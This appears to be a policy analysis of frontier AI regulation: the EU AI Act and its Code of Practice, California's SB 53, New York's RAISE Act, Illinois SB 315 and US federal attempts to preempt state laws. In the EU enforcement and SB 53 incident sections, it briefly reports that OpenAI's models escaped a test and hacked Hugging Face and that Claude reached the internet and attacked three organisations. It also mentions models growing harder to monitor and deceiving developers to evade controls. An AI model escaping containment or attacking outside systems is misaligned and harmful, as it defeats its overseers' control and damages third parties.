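Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that the first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Anthropic, along with Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups that had opposed binding rules in 2023. It does not list the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Google signed, but its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, worried that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

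Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Kaplan had a point about the detail, since Article 55 doesn't mention risk tiers, six-monthly reports or the senior risk officer, separate from research and product development, that the Code suggests. But a duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks is too vague to follow without some detail, and Meta is free to propose a different way of meeting it.

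xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. The chapter most relevant to catastrophic risks was thus the one that xAI found easiest to accept.

### A year of duties without enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so for the first year the AI Office could not fine developers who broke the law.

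The AI Office spent that year discussing risk assessments with developers and suggesting improvements, in what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, recalled its approach as very cooperative. Some developers did more than the Commission could then compel. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its newest model, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Anthropic had not, although it had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported.

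Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If a company offers commitments during an investigation, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

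The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the limit would exceed €9 billion. Unlike California under SB 1047, the EU can fine a company for a safety violation before its model has hurt or threatened anyone.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed parts of the AI Act but not the duties on models. According to WSGR, it delays the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028, but leaves the start of the AI Office's powers at August 2026. The Commission's consolidated text of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Article 53.

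The Omnibus gave the AI Office more to do. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission now has sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It also gained powers to inspect and penalise the companies responsible. In October 2026 the Commission published draft rules for these cases that would normally give it five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

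Even so, the Omnibus probably made EU deadlines less credible. The final text appeared on 24 July 2026, nine days before the high-risk rules were due to begin. Companies that had delayed preparing for those rules benefited, and some may expect the same next time.

### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she didn't name the recipients. She said the Commission had left out some developers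 because it was already in close contact with them. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, put the number of recipients at more than thirty.

By then the AI Office also had two specific cases to look into. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already talking to both companies on 31 July.

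These talks did not satisfy the Commission. By 9 October it had demanded information from both companies, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient. The Commission sent a second set of questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

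On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation, found either company in breach or imposed a fine.

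### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The investigations may depend on the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police the tests themselves, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official thought Hugging Face's customers in the EU were enough for the Act to apply. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, by the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), describes both positions.

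Scannell's reading seems closer to the definition if the models had never been on sale. But Article 55 requires companies to manage risks from a model's development, which would mean little if the Act never covered development. Sources told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies signed a Code that covers a model's entire life, including before release, though a voluntary code can't extend the law. Both also first disclosed their incidents before the Commission could fine anyone, so they may argue that it cannot punish what happened before it had that power.

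The answer matters beyond these two cases because a broad exclusion would let a developer run a very dangerous model internally without any obligations to the AI Office until release.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government has objected to European technology rules throughout this period. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code. The Commission published the Code anyway, and it did not use the Omnibus to change the duties on models.

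The most explicit threat came after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law that governs competition on large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Most frontier developers are American, so the Commission has to expect a similar reaction if it fines one of them under the AI Act.

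This pressure may have eased a little since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping a weakened Trump will be easier to persuade. So far there is little sign that American objections have stopped the AI Office from asking questions, but they could still affect whether it issues fines.

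### How credible the threat is

Binding EU rules on frontier developers became less likely in November 2023, then close to certain a month later. Their likelihood has hardly changed since, even when the prospects of American legislation collapsed, and the remaining doubt is about enforcement.

The AI Office is small for its task. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, and that the Commission has asked for 38 more. The office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. Uuk describes a November 2026 open letter in which several campaign groups and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results.

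Opening an investigation could change companies' behaviour more than raising the maximum fine would, because it could make a fine seem more likely. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion, which faces a maximum fine of €300 million, could save €30 million a year by neglecting its duties. If it expects a 10% chance each year of a €100 million fine, its expected fine is €10 million a year, so neglecting them saves money. If it expects a 50% chance, its expected fine is €50 million, so complying is cheaper. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the possibility that the Commission will order a model off the market, which could cost far more.

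The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, suggests how quickly a case under the AI Act might move. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect. The first fine, €120 million for X, came two years later, in December 2025. A developer that expects the AI Office to work at the same pace should worry about investigations now and fines around 2028.

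The law is moderately strict. The fines are large, and the Commission can recall a model, but the company still decides which risks are acceptable. But the Code requires each framework to be at least "state-of-the-art", so the minimum may rise when a leading developer improves its methods. This makes it harder for weaker companies to free-ride, but it also gives developers a shared interest in not raising the standard too fast.

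No higher legislature can override EU law the way Congress can override California's. The EU could still weaken its own law, as it did with the high-risk rules, and its courts could interpret the research exclusion broadly, but neither possibility gave developers much reason to ignore the duties on released models.

European pressure therefore grew in three steps: negotiators kept the rules from being dropped in December 2023, the duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office gained and used its powers from August 2026. The second step is especially useful for testing the threat explanation because the US government was moving in the opposite direction at the time. It also makes the test harder, because nearly every large developer sells in Europe, and a framework that stayed strong in 2025 may have done so more because of EU rules than because of any remaining fear of American law.

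## State laws that passed: SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. It makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it, but mostly lets them decide what goes into it. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, so developers now face binding rules in three states, though much weaker ones than they were threatened with in 2024.

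### The experts' report

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish how they manage risks and outsiders can check. It also favoured whistleblower protections, independent evaluation of models and a system for reporting harm.

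The report, by Bommasani and colleagues, argued that legislators need not wait for an accident, because good evidence includes simulations, tests and the history of other industries as well as observed harm. Trade groups had attacked SB 1047 because the harms it addressed were theoretical. Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, so the report made it easier for him to sign a law before any catastrophe.

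### What SB 53 makes companies publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses.

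The law may cover few models. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models exceeded the threshold in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. But such estimates are uncertain, and the law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model. Anthropic developed none of the three models, yet it publishes a document designed to comply with the law.

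A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

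As Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision*, the law doesn't define a material modification. The company also doesn't have to list what it changed. It could say that it simplified its framework in light of experience without mentioning that it removed a promise, and readers would have to compare the two versions to find out. Zhu argues that the law should require a list of changes as well as a justification.

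The 30-day deadline also seems to allow a company to weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new version on 2 March and wait until 31 March to explain the change.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The state's law therefore clearly covers models that a company uses but hasn't released, while lawyers still dispute how far the EU's AI Act covers them.

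### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, but the catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must report an incident that has not yet caused harm only if a model deceives the developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI probably had no duty to report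 it under SB 53, unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in this way.

SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill late in the process, so the act does not protect outside experts who test models for a company. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. That law is now more useful to them because a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework.

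An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that their report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without it.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework, or making a materially false statement about its risks or its compliance. It has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

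This is small for companies of this size and far below the maximum under the EU's AI Act. But California could seek several fines at once because the state laws don't clearly limit penalties for a continuing violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 when a violation causes no harm. In the earlier example, a company spends $200 million on computing power for a model and releases it without running the tests it promised. If nothing goes wrong, SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million, while SB 1047 would have allowed only a court order. If criminals use the model to attack a hospital network, the limit under SB 53 is still $1 million per violation, while under SB 1047 it would have been $20 million.

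### No minimum level of safety

SB 53 doesn't require a model to be safe. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis written just before the final votes, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer has to describe its thresholds and its use of outside evaluators, but it can set the thresholds very high and use the evaluators rarely. Even if it concluded that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, it could release the model without breaking SB 53, as long as its framework allowed this and it published an honest summary of its assessment.

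If the threat explanation is right, a law should pull frameworks towards the minimum it sets. SB 53's minimum is so low that a developer could greatly weaken a strong framework without breaking the law. The developer also has a new reason to weaken it, because the attorney general can enforce the developer's specific promises.

But under SB 53, a company that ignores its framework now risks a fine as well as bad publicity, and it can't legally lie about what it has done. The law is therefore more likely to improve compliance with frameworks than to make them stronger.

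### How New York weakened the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The New York bill was considerably stricter, with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. CSIS notes that an earlier version would have stopped developers from deploying high-risk models.

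Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her complaint that the act imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect in January 2027.

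The amendments to the RAISE Act removed the ban on deploying high-risk models and cut the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a specialist regulator. Developers will send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services instead of to the attorney general (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). This office can write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), whereas SB 53 gives no Californian agency the power to set standards for frameworks. The office could therefore make New York's law stricter without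 another vote in the legislature.

### Audits disappear and return

Independent audits were the main way the state bills would have let outsiders verify companies' claims. SB 1047 would have required them every year from 2026. Legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, starting in 2030, and removed it that September to placate opponents. At the same time, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York legislators also dropped their bill's original audit requirement after fierce opposition.

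California therefore followed its experts' report more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. The report, by Bommasani and colleagues, emphasised independent evaluation, but SB 53 requires companies only to disclose how far they use it.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, when they must also start publishing and following a framework. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, where it has fallen short and how well its internal controls work. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on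 the result.

SB 315 was the first American law to require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The firm expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because accountants may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, raises the more basic worry in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will compete to cause them as little trouble as possible. Illinois has given no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules that might prevent this. The ban on payment by results helps only a little, because an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

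The audits also check whether a company has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily.

The table compares the bills. "RAISE before amendment" combines the version that passed in June 2025 with earlier drafts where the table says so.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE before amendment | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
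|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes, in an earlier version | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | In the first version only | None | Yearly from 2028 |
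| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who manage serious risks | In the first version | None | Employees who manage serious risks |

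### Who supported SB 53

Anthropic supported SB 53, after refusing to back the July 2024 version of SB 1047. It praised California for choosing disclosure over the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic noted that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did much of what the bill required. It warned that without a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. This resembles the threat explanation's account of why companies need outside pressure, although Anthropic had the same commercial motive as with SB 1047.

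No other frontier developer appears on the committee's list of supporters and opponents. Most of the opposition came from trade groups. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

The last three groups complained that the bill exempted small companies from most of its duties, although a small company could build a dangerous model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the governor's experts had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The groups' criticism is fair, but it is an argument for a broader law. They also objected to the burden on large developers. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for a possible paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60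 days to correct a violation before the state could punish it.

### Did industry practice set the limit?

There is limited evidence for CSIS's finding that strict state bills failed while modest ones became law. Of the six bills CSIS compared, only SB 1047 had failed. California, New York and Illinois had each passed one, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending. SB 1047 also passed both houses of California's legislature comfortably, so its failure depended on one governor's veto.

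The history of individual provisions supports CSIS's account better. Legislators in California and New York removed audits, large fines and New York's ban on deploying high-risk models before the laws were final. CSIS suggests that SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved towards California's text. Hochul's insistence on matching California is good evidence for this.

Illinois is a partial exception, since its audits go beyond what the other two states would accept. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, three months after Anthropic disclosed what its Mythos model could do to computer security. If that disclosure made legislators more willing to act, states could probably pass stricter laws than before. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes the law as bipartisan.

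CSIS has better support for its finding that the laws resemble what companies already did. In SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but said that not all of them reported consistently. The frameworks came first and the law copied their form, so a resemblance between SB 53 and a developer's framework is not evidence that the developer wrote the framework because it feared SB 53.

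The law copied little of the frameworks' substance. For example, it doesn't require Meta to adopt Anthropic's thresholds or xAI to run OpenAI's tests. A developer had less reason than it might have expected to worry that legislators would turn its best practices into a common standard, but its own promises could now be used against it.

### Two ways to comply

Anthropic has responded by writing a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in addition to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Zhu found that the framework's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. In the framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, which closely follows the wording of SB 53. But the company has removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosted them, so readers can't check its account of what changed.

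If a company keeps two documents and only the compliance document counts as its legal framework, it may be able to make ambitious commitments in the other without risking a fine for breaking them. This could encourage stronger voluntary promises, or leave them as easy to abandon as they were in 2023. However, SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, so the voluntary document still carries some legal risk.

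xAI has taken a more minimal approach. Bullock describes its framework as "barebones", with only a cursory and general account of how it reduces risks, and sees no realistic way for California to demand the detail that its competitors provide. xAI has also published five versions of its framework without any account of what changed between them, according to Zhu. This would break SB 53 only if xAI had made a material change since January 2026, when the law took effect, and hadn't justified it in time.

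The two companies' documents illustrate the main weakness of a law based on disclosure, which is that a company with a detailed framework has more to comply with than a company with a sparse one. The attorney general could more easily catch Anthropic breaking a promise than catch xAI doing so, because Anthropic has made more.

### Enforcement so far

Outsiders can't easily tell how well developers are complying with SB 53. Incident reports and assessments of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first annual summary of incidents in 2027, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports, but both summaries will omit company names.

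Campaigners have therefore relied on what companies publish. In 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with one of its releases. Such a group can complain but can't sue, because only the attorney general can seek a fine. Any such case also depends on what the developer promised in its own framework, so ambiguous wording can help the developer defend itself.

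SB 53's duties add to those in other laws, so older laws still apply. A campaign group might, for example, ask a court to block the development of the most advanced models as an unfair business practice.

Such an order would be far stricter than anything in SB 53 or even SB 1047, and a court seems unlikely to make it. It could still be a serious threat if it would harm the company enough. The effect on safety frameworks is hard to predict. A company might strengthen its framework to show a judge that it takes the risks seriously, or its lawyers might prefer a framework that says less about the dangers, because campaigners could quote any discussion of them in court.

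## Federal deregulation and the attempts to override state laws, January 2025 to March 2026

President Trump took office in January 2025 and immediately removed the only legal duty the federal government had imposed on frontier developers, to report on their most powerful models. He had much less power over the states. By March 2026, Congress had twice dropped provisions that would have overridden state AI laws, and federal agencies had missed most of the deadlines in an executive order against those laws.

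### What Washington can do to a state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt a state law, making it unenforceable. It can do this expressly, by writing that no state may regulate a certain subject. Courts also infer preemption when a company can't obey both federal and state law, or when federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state ones. Express preemption matters most for AI, because there are few federal rules for state laws to conflict with. Even if Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline might survive, since a company that reports within 72 hours obeys both laws.

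An executive order can't preempt state law by itself. The president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, but the court needs grounds in existing law to strike down the state's law. He can also try to withhold federal money or pressure governors and legislators in his own party. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) concludes that only Congress can fully stop the growth of state AI laws.

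Revoking Executive Order 14110, by contrast, required only Trump's signature. The revocation eased developers' obligations only slightly, but it showed that the new administration was unlikely to ask more of them.

### What the companies asked for

Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. In its March submission, OpenAI proposed that companies get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models in return for cooperating voluntarily with the federal government. Google also asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier models. Anthropic focused on national security and urged the government to build up its ability to test models for dangerous capabilities.

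OpenAI's offer resembles the bargain in the threat explanation, in which a company volunteers something to escape a law. But OpenAI offered cooperation with federal officials, not a stricter safety framework. The bargain was also risky for the public, because OpenAI would have had less reason to keep its side once Congress had overridden the states.

### The ten-year moratorium

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws was part of the 2025 budget bill. In May the House passed a version that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of 100 votes. But its provisions have to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband grants.

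The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates Senate opposition to preemption, since even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee failed. Republican leaders were trying again to preempt state laws a few months later.

The AI Action Plan came three weeks after the vote and was milder. It directed agencies not to send AI-related funding to states with burdensome AI rules, but also not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) lists the plan among the administration's executive actions. Like the others, the plan left every state law in force.

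### The defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so legislators often use it to carry provisions that might fail on their own. Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* reported that Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the 2025 bill, perhaps along with rules to protect children online. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

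Both attempts failed for much the same reason. Transformer's commentary *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* points out that their sponsors offered no meaningful federal standard in exchange for overriding state laws. This united child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders in opposition. Some opponents might have accepted a different deal. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, told Tech Brew that he didn't think a patchwork of state laws was a great long-term outcome either, but that the question was whether Congress was solving the problem.

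The defence act that passed later in December contains AI safety provisions, but they mainly bind the government. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes a framework for testing the Defense Department's own AI systems and a committee of officials to plan for artificial general intelligence. Companies that sell AI to the department will also have to meet new security standards, but a developer can avoid these by not selling to the department.

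### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December, nine days after Scalise's concession. The order calls for "a minimally burdensome national standard" and gives several agencies tasks meant to discourage state laws until Congress creates one.

The table shows how far the attempts to override state laws got. Most of the results come from a commentary that the Washington Legal Foundation published on 22 June (WLF, 2026).

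| Agency | Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Not published by 22 June |
| Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | No notice by 22 June |
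| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI alter truthful answers | 11 March 2026 | Not published by 22 June |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national reporting standard that overrides conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Still waiting for the list on 22 June |

The order mainly targeted laws on bias. The only state law it names is Colorado's, which requires companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. But the order's wording is broad enough to threaten frontier safety laws too. Commerce has to list laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 is essentially a disclosure law. The law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*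 included SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws that Commerce might list.

In February, Republican representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy urged Commerce to list the RAISE Act alongside Colorado's law, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. The order also told White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws, with exemptions for laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI, but not for laws on catastrophic risk.

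A national reporting standard was probably the greatest danger to SB 53, because it could have displaced the law's central requirements. It was also one of the least advanced parts of the plan. The Federal Communications Commission couldn't start work on it until Commerce published its list, and it is doubtful whether the commission's powers extend to AI models.

### Has the task force sued over a frontier safety law?

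The federal government had apparently not sued over SB 53 by early December 2026. The Justice Department is known to have taken xAI's side against a state in two cases, but both concern other kinds of law.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's AI bias law, and the federal government asked to join the case on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintentional differences between groups but permits discrimination meant to promote diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order. WLF credits the intervention to the task force, but when Axios asked whether it was part of the task force's work, the department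 didn't say (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

WLF calls the case the task force's first win. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the federal government intervened, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Because the court's order followed the state's agreement to pause, it is poor evidence that the law was unconstitutional. Legislators also moved to replace the law with a narrower one, but Colorado's politicians had been trying to amend it before xAI sued.

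In August the department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for making fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). It filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its opinion without suing anyone (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*). The judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited three months after the law passed to sue (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge didn't consider whether the law was likely to violate the First Amendment, and xAI has appealed.

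A third case is more relevant to SB 53. In it, xAI is challenging a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A federal court refused to block the law, and California has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. If California wins, SB 53 will look safer, since it also makes companies publish information they might prefer to keep private. If California loses, the task force could use the ruling to argue against SB 53. The comparison isn't exact, because a court might care more about preventing a catastrophe than about informing consumers.

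The Justice Department would find SB 53 harder to challenge than Colorado's law. The equal-protection argument it used in Colorado would not work against a law about catastrophic risk. It could argue that California is regulating business in other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the pigs came from other states. The department also has no obvious company to join it in a suit. WLF notes that it relied on xAI to bring the Colorado suit and would have more difficulty bringing cases on its own. Anthropic supported SB 53, and several other large developers already did much of what it requires, so they would gain little from a suit that made them look opposed to safety.

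### The broadband money

The money the order threatened to withhold came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which Congress created to bring fast internet to places that lack it. The administration had made states choose cheaper building plans, which left a large surplus. States had hoped to spend this "non-deployment" money on other things, but the order would deny it to any state with a listed AI law. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) put the delayed funds at about $20 billion, an average of about $400 million for each of the fifty states.

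This is a lot of money for a small state, but the legal basis for withholding it is weak. The condition must relate to the programme's purpose, and it can't be so severe that states have no real choice. A lawyer quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* thought the order told Commerce to explain how conflicting AI laws threaten broadband networks in order to meet the first requirement. It is hard to see how a duty to publish a safety framework would hinder broadband construction in rural areas. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) told the agency in charge that it "cannot prohibit or limit" how states use the money if they stay within the broad terms Congress set.

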